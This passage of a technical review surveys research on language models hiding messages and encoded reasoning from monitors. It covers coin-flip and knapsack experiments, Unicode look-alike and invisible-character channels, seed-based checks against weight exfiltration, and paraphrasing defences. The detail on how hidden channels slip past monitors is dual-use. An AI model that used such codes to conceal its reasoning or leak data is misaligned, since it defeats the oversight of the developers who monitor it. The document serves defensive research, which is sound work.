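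The stories provide weaker evidence than the coin flips. Skaf and colleagues ran their test with supplied letters only on the coin task, and the model could already answer the story questions fairly well before training. Some of the published examples look more like confusion than a code. In one, the model treats "Mixology" as somebody's name. In early runs, an instruction to give the final answer in lower case led the model to write names in lower case too, which avoided the penalty. The researchers then removed the instruction.

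Whether a substitute such as "times" counts as a code depends on the definition. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a particular monitor can't detect it and the model needs the specific tokens to reach its answer. Their monitor only searched for listed strings, so even a common synonym could qualify. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning remains legible. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) puts such substitutions in a separate category, ciphered reasoning, where the symbols are visible but their meaning has shifted.

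Anyone who knows English can read a synonym without a key. "R" and "L" are a code in that the model could have picked any two letters, but the surrounding sentences are plainly about coin flips, so a reader could work out the key almost at once. Neither is encoded reasoning as Roger and Greenblatt define it, because neither hides the reasoning from a reader. The experiments do show that penalising words can remove them and leave the reasoning in place, so a developer who sees forbidden terms disappear during training shouldn't conclude that the model has stopped thinking about the subject.

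Even these simple substitutes were hard for the models to discover. Only one of the three final coin-flip runs found a good solution in six hours of training. Models learned faster when the prompt suggested substitute words or when the researchers mixed successful examples into the training data. This suggests that the small model could use an arbitrary code fairly easily but had trouble finding one.

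### What models can do when asked

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could pass hidden messages, and reported a possible first sign of encoded reasoning. Schulz and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4.5 had to track a direction through 3 to 12 moves and hide the intermediate steps in an answer about something else. It scored about 75.5% with either of two hiding methods, compared with 72.1% when it did not try to hide anything. One method seemed to help with three to five moves, but the benefit faded with longer sequences.

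OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven models of similar ability. Two showed a similar improvement. But the instructions for hiding the steps also explained the task more fully than the comparison prompt did. When the researchers added that explanation to the comparison prompt, one method no longer helped. The other still helped the same two models, by 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points in a larger follow-up.

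Even this remaining benefit did not come from encoded reasoning. When the researchers decoded the answers, the hidden steps were no more accurate than chance, so the models could not have been reading them back. Answers with better hidden steps were also no more likely to be right. Schulz and colleagues think that trying to encode each step may have prompted the models to work through the problem one move at a time, but they haven't tested this.

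Karpov tested the two skills separately. In the first test, 34 models had to hide a given sequence of digits in an answer to an everyday question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall. With four digits to hide, it got the whole sequence right in 54% of trials and 92% of the individual digits right. The share of correct digits fell to 79% at eight digits, 46% at ten, 29% at 16 and 12% at 50. According to the paper's text, no model got a whole sequence right at 16 digits or more, but a table in the paper lists Grok Code Fast at 4% for 16 digits and 1% for 26.

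Models did much better when every number in the sequence was a single digit. Claude Opus 4.5 then hid all eight digits correctly in every trial. This result is less impressive because the sequences count up in equal steps, and only three such sequences of eight single digits exist. There are more possible sequences of four single digits, which may explain why the same model managed only 77% with those. Averaged over all lengths, the share of correct numbers rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. The low scores of newer GPT models partly reflect their frequent refusals to do the task.

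In the second test, five models had to solve a problem and hide their working in an answer to an unrelated question. Karpov chose problems that each model could nearly always solve with ordinary written reasoning but usually got wrong without it. A trial counted as a success only if the model found the right answer, avoided detection by a monitor, and failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 dots. The dots were included to test whether merely producing more tokens helps. The success rate was at most 11% for any combination of model and problem type, and zero for most.

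All five models did better with the dots than with encoded reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the dots that it didn't solve with undetected hidden reasoning, and none the other way round. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 14 and 11. Trying to hide the reasoning seems to have made the problems harder to solve.

Schulz and colleagues found the same pattern in models available in July 2026. They asked eight leading models to hide the results of a ten-step calculation in ordinary text. When the prompt supplied the results, several models could hide nearly all of them. When the models had to compute the results themselves, they got the first few right and did no better than chance on the rest. On the shell game, no model scored higher with encoded reasoning than with no written steps. In these studies, monitors that did not know the code missed many hidden messages, but they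 usually caught encoded reasoning when it produced correct answers. The main exception was the knapsack task.

On that task, GPT-5.5 succeeded where eight other models failed. It hid all 24 steps of a calculation correctly and got the final answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote no steps. Guessing would score 50%. This clearly shows that a leading model can do encoded reasoning from a prompt alone, although only with a very convenient cover text and a very simple calculation.

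### How training changes the picture

Prompting is a weak test of what a model could learn, so Schulz and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for hiding the right values without arousing a monitor's suspicion. With ordinary maths questions as cover, the model learned to pass messages in about a hundred steps. Its encoded reasoning reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, where guessing would score 50%. When they let the model invent its own code, its encoded reasoning stayed just above chance. On the knapsack task it reached 100% in about 20 steps.

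The researchers then made the knapsack training more realistic by rewarding only the final answer, as many developers do. The smaller model learned nothing in the same amount of training. But the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was answering perfectly by step 30, and it hid the intermediate values correctly although no reward depended on them. The model didn't have to invent the code, which the prompt had described, but it started using the code because doing so helped it answer.

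The successful models seem to have relied on the hidden values, at least after the first few steps. In the two knapsack runs with reinforcement learning, an altered value carried over into 84% and 71% of later values. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had learned the running total through fine-tuning, mostly ignored an error in the first four positions but followed later errors 80% to 95% of the time. It could apparently do three or four steps internally and needed the text after that. Nemotron-3-Super, with the same training, more often returned to the correct values, so a model can learn to write accurate hidden steps without depending on them much.

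This also explains why models that fail at encoded reasoning still get the first few hidden values right. They compute those values internally and then pass them on as a message. As models learn to do more steps without writing them down, they will more easily pass a test with a fixed number of steps in this way. Evaluators will need longer or harder problems to distinguish encoded reasoning from messages that carry values computed internally.

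There are good reasons to think these experiments understate the risk. Researchers only prompted the leading models and used the strongest training on small and mid-sized ones. On the knapsack task, the more capable model was the one that succeeded, both with prompting and with outcome-only rewards. Refusals also hide some ability. Claude models often declined to take part, so Schulz and colleagues could include one only on the knapsack task. Some codes may also suit models better than any the researchers thought of.

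In other ways the experiments overstate it. The researchers usually described the code, gave worked examples or rewarded each correct hidden value, and the calculations were far simpler than planning something harmful. A model in normal training would have to discover the code and learn that it is useful at the same time, and the coin-flip runs suggest that this is hard.

The second reading has become harder to defend for messages. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents learned to pass on a secret without being given a code, using only feedback on whether the receiver had guessed correctly. Passing one of four possible values is much simpler than encoding reasoning, but the result shows that a capable model may not need to be taught a code.

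The replications by Schulz and colleagues don't cover GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI found that Astra seemed unable to hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, which agrees with their results. The evidence therefore suggests that current models can hide messages, but can encode reasoning only when the cover text leaves them many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues point out that the transcripts of AI agents contain many such choices, including variable names in code. A monitor can't tell from a single name whether it was arbitrary, but a developer can remove many of these choices by fixing them in advance.

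## Reducing a text to one standard form

Canonicalisation means rewriting a text by fixed rules so that equivalent versions become identical. If a sender hides a message in the choice between equivalent versions, the receiver gets the same text whichever version the sender chose, and can't recover the message even with the key. Whoever applies the rules doesn't need to know the code, or even whether there is one, so canonicalisation works equally well against schemes that no one could detect.

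Let X be the text the sender writes and f(X) its standard form. The entropy of the text, which is the ceiling on any payload brought in from outside, splits into two parts:

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X)).

The last term is the average number of bits needed to identify the original text once the standard form is known. Canonicalisation removes exactly this part, but a sender can still use the other part, H(f(X)).

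Standardising a text blocks a hidden message only if the receiver never sees the original. If a monitor standardises only its own copy, everyone else still receives the hidden message. When the receiver is the model itself, the developer has to replace the text in the model's context before the model continues.

### Characters

A text's characters can hold far more hidden bits than its words. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a program could hide by swapping characters for look-alikes and inserting invisible ones. A character with k interchangeable forms carries log₂ k bits, an average of 4.78 bits per character in English. Each gap between characters can hold nothing or one of four invisible characters, which adds 2.30 bits. Before rounding, the two figures add up to 7.09 bits per character, more than ten times the entropy per character that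 Roger and Greenblatt measured in a model's ordinary answers.

That total includes substitutes that a reader would notice, such as the extra-wide letters in East Asian fonts. When Nemecek and colleagues counted only substitutes that Unicode's security rules allow in identifiers, the total fell from 4.78 bits to 1.42.

Odd characters in a text don't prove that it contains a hidden code. In April 2025, the education company Rumi reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were leaving unusual narrow spaces in long answers, and people took them for a hidden watermark. OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. A developer can standardise the spaces without knowing which explanation is right.

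Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often has several ways to store the same text. For example, Ç can be one character or a C followed by a cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms. NFC and NFD merge only versions that should always look and behave the same. NFC joins letters to their accents where it can, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD also merge "compatibility" variants, such as extra-wide letters, superscripts and fractions stored as one character.

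The table shows how much of the hidden capacity survived each treatment in the study by Nemecek and colleagues, averaged over 40 language varieties.

| Treatment | What it mainly removes | Capacity left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NFC | Different encodings of one character | 99% |
| Stripping characters that mix scripts within a word | Look-alikes from other scripts | 93% |
| NFKC | Compatibility variants | 83% |
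| Mapping listed look-alikes to a shared form | Look-alike letters | 68% |
| Copying and pasting through a program that drops zero-width characters | Invisible characters | 51% |
| Look-alike mapping, NFKC-style merging, and removal of invisible characters and unusual spaces | All of these | Detection no better than chance |

NFC, the form that web standards recommend, does almost nothing here. NFKC deals with fewer look-alikes than people often expect. It left 93% of the pairs from different scripts unchanged, because a Cyrillic "а" is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one. It also missed 4% of the compatibility pairs, because the researchers' Python library used an older version of Unicode that lacked some of the newer characters.

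NFKC can also change the meaning of a text. It turns a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, so 2⁵ becomes 25, a serious error in a mathematical chain of thought. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

The look-alike list has a similar problem, because it is meant to catch impostor names, not to produce readable text. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo quotes the standard's warning that the results are "not suitable for display to users". One of the 31 disagreements is over the old-fashioned long s (ſ), which the look-alike list turns into "f" and NFKC turns into "s", according to a follow-up post, *confusable detection without nfkc*. A developer who uses both therefore has to run them in a consistent order. Both should also run on the complete text, because joining two normalised strings can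 produce one that is not normalised.

Deleting a few well-known invisible characters is not enough either. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 control and format characters tested in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file were invisible. Another group, the Unicode "tags", mirrors the ordinary keyboard characters. Almost no font displays them, but several leading models read them as normal text and follow instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). However, deleting every invisible character would damage text in Arabic and several South Asian scripts, which use invisible joiners to change how letters connect.

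For English prose and most program code, listing the allowed characters is probably safer than listing the forbidden ones. A rule could keep the 95 printable characters of ASCII (the basic English character set), replace common extras such as curly quotation marks with fixed equivalents, and reject everything else. The list would need extra entries for mathematical symbols and for characters in foreign names.

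Spacing needs its own rule, because all four Unicode normalization forms leave ASCII text unchanged. A second space after a full stop, a space at the end of a line and an extra blank line all survive. A program can reduce each run of spaces to one and allow only one blank line between paragraphs, except in languages such as Python, where indentation is part of the code.

### Tokens

Token boundaries can also carry bits. For example, a model can write "nobody" as one token or as "no" followed by "body" (*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, 2025). A six-letter word has five places where a boundary could fall, so it can be split in at most 32 ways, enough to carry five bits. Fewer splits are available in practice because not every fragment is in the vocabulary, but *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of ways to split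 a text generally grows exponentially with its length.

Converting the tokens to plain text and splitting it again removes this choice completely, because a tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, always splits the same text the same way. This happens automatically when one agent sends plain text to another. For a chain of thought, the developer would have to stop the model, split the text again and have the model reread it, which takes extra computation.

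It is unclear whether models could use token boundaries as notes to themselves. *Broken Tokens?* finds that models cope well with unusual ways of splitting text into tokens, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that how well they cope varies by language. But a model that answers well despite an unusual splitting may not be able to read the splitting as a signal.

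Splitting the text into tokens again doesn't affect a payload in the words themselves. Re-splitting used to cause decoding errors in hiding schemes, but Yan and colleagues list six methods for dealing with these errors, four of which eliminate them. According to *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026), most such methods let the receiver work directly from the plain text.

### Lists, layout and program code

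Suppose an answer lists eight items whose order doesn't matter. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so the order can carry log₂(8!), or about 15.3, bits of hidden information. Sorting the list alphabetically leaves only one possible order, so this removes all 15.3 bits.

Sorting the list doesn't change which eight items are in it. If the model picked them from 20 equally suitable candidates, there were 125,970 possible selections, which can carry another 16.9 bits. In the formula above, H(X) is 32.2 bits, H(f(X)) is 16.9 and sorting removes the other 15.3. A rule that preserves meaning can't remove the remaining 16.9 bits, because the choice of items is part of the content.

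The program has to standardise the wording of each item before sorting the list, because a model could otherwise change an item's position by writing "automobile" instead of "car". Someone also has to check that the list isn't a ranking or a set of instructions, where the order matters.

Headings, bold type and bullet points offer similar choices. A fixed template removes them by letting the model supply only the values. For example, a program might ask the model for a verdict and a score from 1 to 10, then print them with the same labels every time. The score can still carry 3.3 bits, and adding a free-text comments field restores most of the capacity.

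A formatter removes much of the variation in program code by reading the code's structure and printing it again with standard spacing and line breaks. Formatters normally keep comments, which another program can delete. They also keep variable names, which Schulz and colleagues identified as a likely place for hidden values. A program can rename variables in order of appearance, as v1, v2 and so on. This makes the code harder to follow, but a monitor can read the original while the next agent gets the renamed version. Names that other programs depend on must not change.

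It can be hard to tell which versions of a program are equivalent. Alan Turing's work on computability implies that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same way. Even regrouping a sum from (a + b) + c to a + (b + c) can change the result slightly, because computers round as they calculate. A tool that must preserve a program's behavior can safely merge only the versions it can show to be equivalent, and the remaining choices can still carry a payload.

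### Fixing the randomness in advance

Another way to remove the sender's choice of tokens is to fix the random seed in advance. The seed is the starting number for the random generator that a program uses to draw tokens from a model's probabilities, so the same seed and probabilities produce the same tokens. A checker with the seed and a trusted copy of the model can then recompute which token should have appeared at each position. The sender must not be able to choose the seed, because a sender who could try 1,024 seeds and keep the most useful answer could send up to ten bits.

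*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for a company whose servers an attacker has taken over. The attacker wants to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, by hiding them in ordinary answers. A separate trusted server takes a random sample of logged answers, runs each one through the model in a single pass, repeats the random draws used to choose its tokens, and compares the results with the logged tokens. Checking an answer this way is several times faster than generating it.

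The tokens don't always match even on an honest server, because rounding errors vary between machines and with the server's workload. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched, and that there were usually only two or three alternatives where they didn't. The checker therefore estimates how easily rounding could have produced each token and accepts tokens that score above a threshold.

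The number of tokens the checker would accept limits how much information the server can leak. If the checker would accept any of Aₜ tokens at position t, the server can send at most log₂ Aₜ bits there, and adding these up gives a limit for the whole answer. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If there are two acceptable tokens at each of these positions and one everywhere else, the limit is 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token, or about 20 bits in an answer of 1,000 tokens.

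Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit only slightly above this, but they assume that the receiver doesn't know the seed, the sender has limited time to search for useful answers, and the open positions occur independently. They acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more open positions. They describe a second bound as stronger, but with the same numbers its printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token, which is much weaker.

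On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models tested, the check limited the leak to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send by filling all its traffic with stolen data. An unchecked server could send a one-terabyte model in about a day. With the check, this would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 0.01 in its abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions.

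Karvonen and colleagues used the same kind of check to find faulty or altered servers. It could almost perfectly identify a model running at reduced (4-bit) precision from 300 tokens, and a wrong seed from 100 to 500 tokens. A simpler test based only on the tokens' probabilities did little better than guessing once the researchers adjusted the altered model's randomness to compensate. The seed check still worked, but it requires the model's weights and the seed, and the researchers did not test it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models by drafting several tokens ahead.

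A patient attacker can hide among the mismatches that honest servers produce. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found these mismatches at 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens, depending on the model, and at least one in 41% to 87% of answers, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless. Their monitor instead adds up evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long it runs, as long as future traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up.

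This monitor detected attackers who didn't know the seed and leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to detect, because they could change tokens only where rounding could plausibly explain the change. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected one who leaked 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected one who leaked 0.030 bits per token within the test's 250 answers. At that rate, stealing a large model would be very slow, but leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take only about 4,200 tokens.

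More basically, the check can't detect a payload that the model's own weights produce. If a model has learned to write "large" when the hidden answer is yes, the trusted copy will also write "large", and the tokens will match. Rinberg and colleagues state one case of this in a footnote: their scheme offers no defence if the model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. Checking the seed can expose software that chooses tokens to fit a payload, including the schemes that come close to the entropy ceiling, but not encoded reasoning.

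### Why free prose has no standard form

Removing a code that the weights produce requires standardising the wording itself, and nobody has a rule that does this for ordinary prose. Such a rule would have to sort texts into groups of equivalents, with each text in exactly one group. Near-synonyms don't sort this way because they can replace each other only in some contexts. "Big" can replace "large" in "a large dog", and "important" can replace "big" in "a big decision", but "important" can't replace "large" in "a large dog". A rule that merged all words that sometimes replace each other would destroy the meaning of the text. A safer rule would need a list of the contexts in which each replacement works, and no complete list exists.

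A standard form also has to fix sentence structure, because a writer can put a cause before or after its effect, or split one sentence into two. Ten independent choices of this kind, with two options each, give 1,024 versions of the same passage, enough to carry ten bits. A rule that fixes three of the choices still leaves seven bits, and a model under training pressure could move its hidden information to the remaining choices.

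Restricting a system to a few dozen approved sentences can work for a narrow subject, where those sentences cover everything it has to report. But a chain of thought about an unfamiliar problem needs sentences that nobody has approved in advance. Rewriting it takes a person or a model that can judge meaning, and neither can guarantee that two passages with the same meaning will end up with the same wording.

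## Paraphrasing a text and measuring what survives

A paraphraser is a model that replaces the sender's wording with its own while keeping the meaning. Unlike a formatter, it doesn't turn equivalent texts into one standard text. A hidden message disappears completely only if the new wording doesn't depend on the old. Paraphrasing doesn't guarantee this, so it's necessary to measure how much of the message survives.

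Roger and Greenblatt did this in 2023, and much of the later work on paraphrasing builds on their experiment.

### How the 2023 experiment worked

The experiment had four steps for each question:

1. A writer received a random payload and answered the question while hiding the payload in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrote the answer.
3. A decoder that knew the code read the question and the rewritten answer, and tried to recover the payload.
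4. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing, by comparing each version with a reference answer.

The quality score rules out a writer that hides a lot of information in a bad answer, which training would discourage a model from giving. It also rules out a paraphraser that removes any payload by deleting the text.

Roger and Greenblatt used six hiding schemes. Two adapted text watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's token probabilities, and ran on Llama2-7B-Chat. For the other four, they instructed GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to hide the payload in the answer, for example through the opening sentence or an invented acronym. These four carried between 4 and 30 bits per answer. GPT-3.5 did all the paraphrasing. In one version, it had to keep all the information in the answer. In the "context-aware" version, it also saw the question and kept only the relevant information.

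These six schemes were deliberately stronger than any code a 2023 model could probably manage on its own, so a paraphraser that defeats them should also defeat a model's own codes. This reasoning fails if a model finds a stronger code, which is more plausible now than in 2023.

Roger and Greenblatt also assume that the defender can adapt the paraphraser to the writer's code but the writer can't adapt in return, because a developer can freeze the writer's weights and then train a paraphraser against it. They therefore left out tricks that such training would probably stop, such as text that gets the paraphraser to ignore its instructions, or answer layouts that it happens to leave unchanged. They did not train a paraphraser themselves, so their result assumes that training would stop these tricks.

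### Turning decoded payloads into bits

Let n be the number of bits in the payload and f the share of answers from which the decoder recovers it exactly. The estimated capacity, in bits per answer, is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

The formula treats every failure as total, as if the receiver got one of the other 2ⁿ − 1 payloads at random. The two subtracted terms measure the resulting uncertainty.

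Suppose the payload has four bits and the decoder recovers it half the time, so f = 0.5. The first subtracted term is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5. The second is 0.5 × log₂(15/0.5), or about 2.45. The capacity is therefore 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits. This is well below two bits, half the payload, because the receiver doesn't know which of the decoded payloads are right. If the decoder did no better than guessing, f would be 1/16 and the capacity would be zero.

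The estimate can be too low when a failed decoding still recovers some of the bits. If three of the four bits always arrive and the fourth is random, the decoder gets the whole payload right half the time and the formula still gives 1.05, but the receiver learns three bits. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that the formula underestimates capacity. They tried two other estimates and say the results did not depend much on which one they used, although one of the two drastically underestimated the capacity of some schemes.

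An average can also hide rare successes. If a 30-bit payload arrives intact in one answer out of 20, the formula gives only about 1.2 bits per answer. For a developer worried about a leaked password, that one intact payload matters more than the average.

### What got through in 2023

After paraphrasing, the capacity was below 2 bits per answer in almost every case. Average answer lengths ranged from about 750 to 1,300 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is at most 2.7 bits per kilobyte, compared with the paper's headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the acronym scheme and one in which the model devised its own code conveyed more than one bit per answer, and they reduced answer quality the most.

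Before paraphrasing, the entropy of ordinary answers set a ceiling of roughly 600 bits per kilobyte, about 200 times the headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. Most of that difference existed before the paraphraser was applied, because the largest payloads in the four instruction-based schemes were only 30 bits per answer, or about 20 to 40 bits per kilobyte. The experiment shows that paraphrasing removed most of what these six schemes hid, but not that it would cut a much more efficient code to 3 bits per kilobyte.

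The headline result also depends on a filter for suspicious answers, because some payloads look like part of the meaning and so survive paraphrasing. In one of the paper's examples, the writer used a six-letter payload as the name of a town in a story, and the paraphraser kept it, as it would have kept the name of a real town.

Roger and Greenblatt give a simple model of this problem. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each spot an n-bit payload with probability q, independently of each other. The payload gets through when the decoder finds it and the paraphraser misses it, which gives roughly n × q × (1 − q) bits per answer. With 30 bits and q = 0.9, this is 2.7 bits, so a paraphraser as good as the decoder at spotting the payload can still let a lot of information through.

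The filter used GPT-3.5 to rate how suspicious each answer looked, and high ratings counted against the writer. This exposed the plain acronym scheme. A version that checked its own answers and replaced suspicious ones with ordinary answers still got an average of 2 bits through without a penalty. By the formula, that means about 8% of answers delivered all 30 bits.

Paraphrasing had little effect on quality for the maths questions but reduced performance on the open-ended ones by about 8%. On maths, the context-aware paraphraser kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, and did better than having GPT-3.5 write new reasoning around GPT-4's final answer. So it was passing on GPT-4's ideas, not just solving the problem again.

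However, the maths score measured how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was correct. In one printed example, the paraphraser redid a multiplication and changed the answer to a probability question from 1/20 to 1/208. Neither answer is right, but a developer who wants the meaning preserved would presumably want to know about the change.

### Why a low density can still be enough

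At 3 bits per kilobyte, 100 kilobytes of reasoning (around 25,000 tokens at four characters per token) could hold 300 bits. In principle, that is enough for two 128-bit encryption keys or about 30 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. Getting close to this total would require a code that spreads each payload over many passages so that the receiver can correct errors.

A limit of 3 bits per kilobyte affects encoded reasoning more than messages. A model that reasons in encoded text has to recover each value before it can work out the next, and a ten-bit value would take more than three kilobytes of text. A message such as a stolen key can be spread over a longer text because its recipient can wait. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that the limit makes encoded reasoning "mostly useless". This is reasonable for short answers but less clear for a model that writes for hours, and it has little bearing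 on leaks.

A developer who wants to protect a particular secret should therefore limit the total number of bits. If the true density after paraphrasing is 3 bits per kilobyte, a 128-bit key needs about 43 kilobytes. A yes-or-no answer needs only about a third of a kilobyte, so no practical length limit would stop it.

### Who adapts last

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that if a developer runs the paraphraser while training the writer, the writer may learn a code that survives paraphrasing. It cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two models trained against a paraphraser still colluded. However, training with a paraphraser also discourages the writer's reasoning from drifting into language the paraphraser can't understand, because the writer performs worse when it does.

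The roadmap's alternative is to train without a paraphraser and add one only at deployment. If the model performs as well as before, this is some evidence that it wasn't relying on its exact wording. If it performs worse because it had learned to encode its reasoning, the developer could train it with one paraphraser and deploy it with a very different one.

A model may be able to adapt to paraphrasing even when its weights are frozen. Dineen and colleagues tested this with their pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which had to pass on one of four values. When the researchers paraphrased the messages of pairs that had already developed a code, the share of correct guesses fell from 98.8% to 45%, against 25% by chance. Three other pairs, whose messages were paraphrased from the start, were guessing correctly 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the time by round 60.

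Applying the 2023 formula to these scores gives about 0.14 bits per message for the pairs that first encountered the paraphraser late, and 0.8 to 1.3 bits for those that had practised with it. Three pairs is a small sample, and some of the rewrites changed facts. Still, the result suggests that a writer can keep adapting after its training ends. These agents adapted because they remembered earlier rounds and found out whether each guess was correct. Clearing their histories between tasks would probably help prevent this, since receivers without their history scored near chance on the original messages.

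### A paraphraser that can't read the code

A paraphraser that understands the code could copy the payload into its new wording. It might be working with the writer, or it might have instructions to keep all the information and count the payload as information. Roger and Greenblatt therefore want a paraphraser too weak to read the code, so they used GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's answers.

A copy of the model that wrote the text is the worst choice of paraphraser, and another model from the same family may not be much better. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* tested models on reasoning that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had written in a cipher, and GPT-4.1 seemed to get more information from the text than the newer GPT-5. This may be because related models can use the same codes more easily, although GPT-5 may also have been more likely to avoid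 the task.

Useful models that couldn't learn a code are getting harder to find. Even the small models that Skaf and colleagues trained learned to use substitutes for forbidden words. A developer now has to rely on the paraphraser having had no chance to learn this particular writer's code. That means not training the two together, and preferably giving the paraphraser no memory of earlier texts.

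Knowing the code helps a developer who trusts the paraphraser. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that codes in a model's habits of reasoning survive ordinary paraphrasing better than codes in keywords. Telling a trusted paraphraser which habit to remove cut the share of messages recovered intact by a further 58 to 72 percentage points. However, the developer has to know or guess where the code is.

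### Rewriting enough without changing the facts

A paraphrase may be too light to remove the code or so heavy that it damages the content. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* measured this trade-off with summaries of loan applications. The researchers trained a model to hide the applicant's nationality in each summary as one bit, and then to decide on the loan from the summary. The correct decision depended on nationality, so the model's accuracy showed whether the bit had survived. Before paraphrasing, accuracy was 100% for every code.

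The paraphraser was the same base model with one of two sets of instructions. The mild instructions were to keep every detail, and the aggressive ones were to disrupt any feature that might carry a code. The table shows the accuracy of decisions after each kind of paraphrase.

| Where the bit was | After mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
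| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between "employment" and "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |

Guessing would score 50%, and only the code in active and passive sentences fell to that level. The 38% is misleading, because a receiver that noticed most of its decisions were wrong could reverse them and be right 62% of the time. Two other codes, which used the content of the summary, scored 95% or better under both paraphrases.

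The aggressive paraphraser only partly removed the heading and list codes. A formatter could have removed them completely, with almost no effort and without changing the facts. It is therefore worth standardising a text with a formatter as well as paraphrasing it, preferably after the paraphrase, so that the formatter also removes any layout the paraphraser copied.

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code. It turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, and 12 years into "a decade and a half". When the researchers used it on summaries with no hidden code, a separate model became more likely to approve loans, probably because the vaguer wording had removed some of the unfavorable information. The model's accuracy on applications it should reject fell from 67% to 59%.

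The researchers planted these simple codes through fine-tuning and tested them in one artificial task. They point out that codes that emerge in ordinary training may be messier and easier to disrupt. A paraphraser trained for this might also manage the trade-off better than one following general instructions.

Some material is hard to paraphrase. In an example from Roger and Greenblatt, a cryptographic program contains a large prime number. A weak paraphraser may detect that the number could be a payload but be unable to produce another one that works. Similarly, two function calls in a program may be interchangeable, but a paraphraser that doesn't understand the rest of the code can't safely swap them. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the writer for choices like these, so that it has to use a standard prime or follow a fixed coding style.

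The problem gets worse as the capability gap between the writer and the paraphraser grows. In 2023 the gap was one generation of models. If the only models a developer trusts can't follow the writer's reasoning, paraphrasing will damage the reasoning that made the stronger model worth using.

### Where the paraphrase has to go

Like a standardised text, a paraphrase stops encoded reasoning only if it replaces the original in the model's own context, not just in the monitor's copy. The developer also has to delete the internal results the model stored while processing the original, and have it process the new version from the start of the changed passage. Otherwise the model could still use the old wording.

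The roadmap says the paraphraser can rewrite the whole chain of thought just before the model answers, or rewrite each part before the model continues reasoning. In the first case, the model can use its hidden information until the reasoning ends, including when it decides what to do with its tools. In the second, it can use that information only until the next paraphrase. If the paraphraser runs after every kilobyte, the model can hide as much within each kilobyte as it could without paraphrasing, but only a few bits should carry over to the next.

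Shorter passages leave less room for hidden steps but require more interruptions. They also give the paraphraser less context, which probably makes mistakes more likely.

In October 2023, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the price and about 50% to the time, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast. The 5% is for rewriting a finished output, so rereading the paraphrase would cost extra. For a model that has to wait for each paraphrase before it continues, the delay is a bigger problem than the price. Roger and Greenblatt think the loss of quality could be negligible for programming, planning, maths, medicine and law, but expect a real loss in poetry and other writing where the exact words matter.

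### Newer evidence from text watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical mark that lets a provider recognise its model's output. In the most common type, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which possible next tokens are "green", and the model picks those more often. A detector with the key checks whether the text contains more green tokens than expected by chance.

Watermarks are useful evidence because they are much more redundant than the payloads considered so far. A basic watermark spreads a single bit, marked or unmarked, over hundreds of tokens. If paraphrasing erases a watermark, it should also erase most denser codes of the same type.

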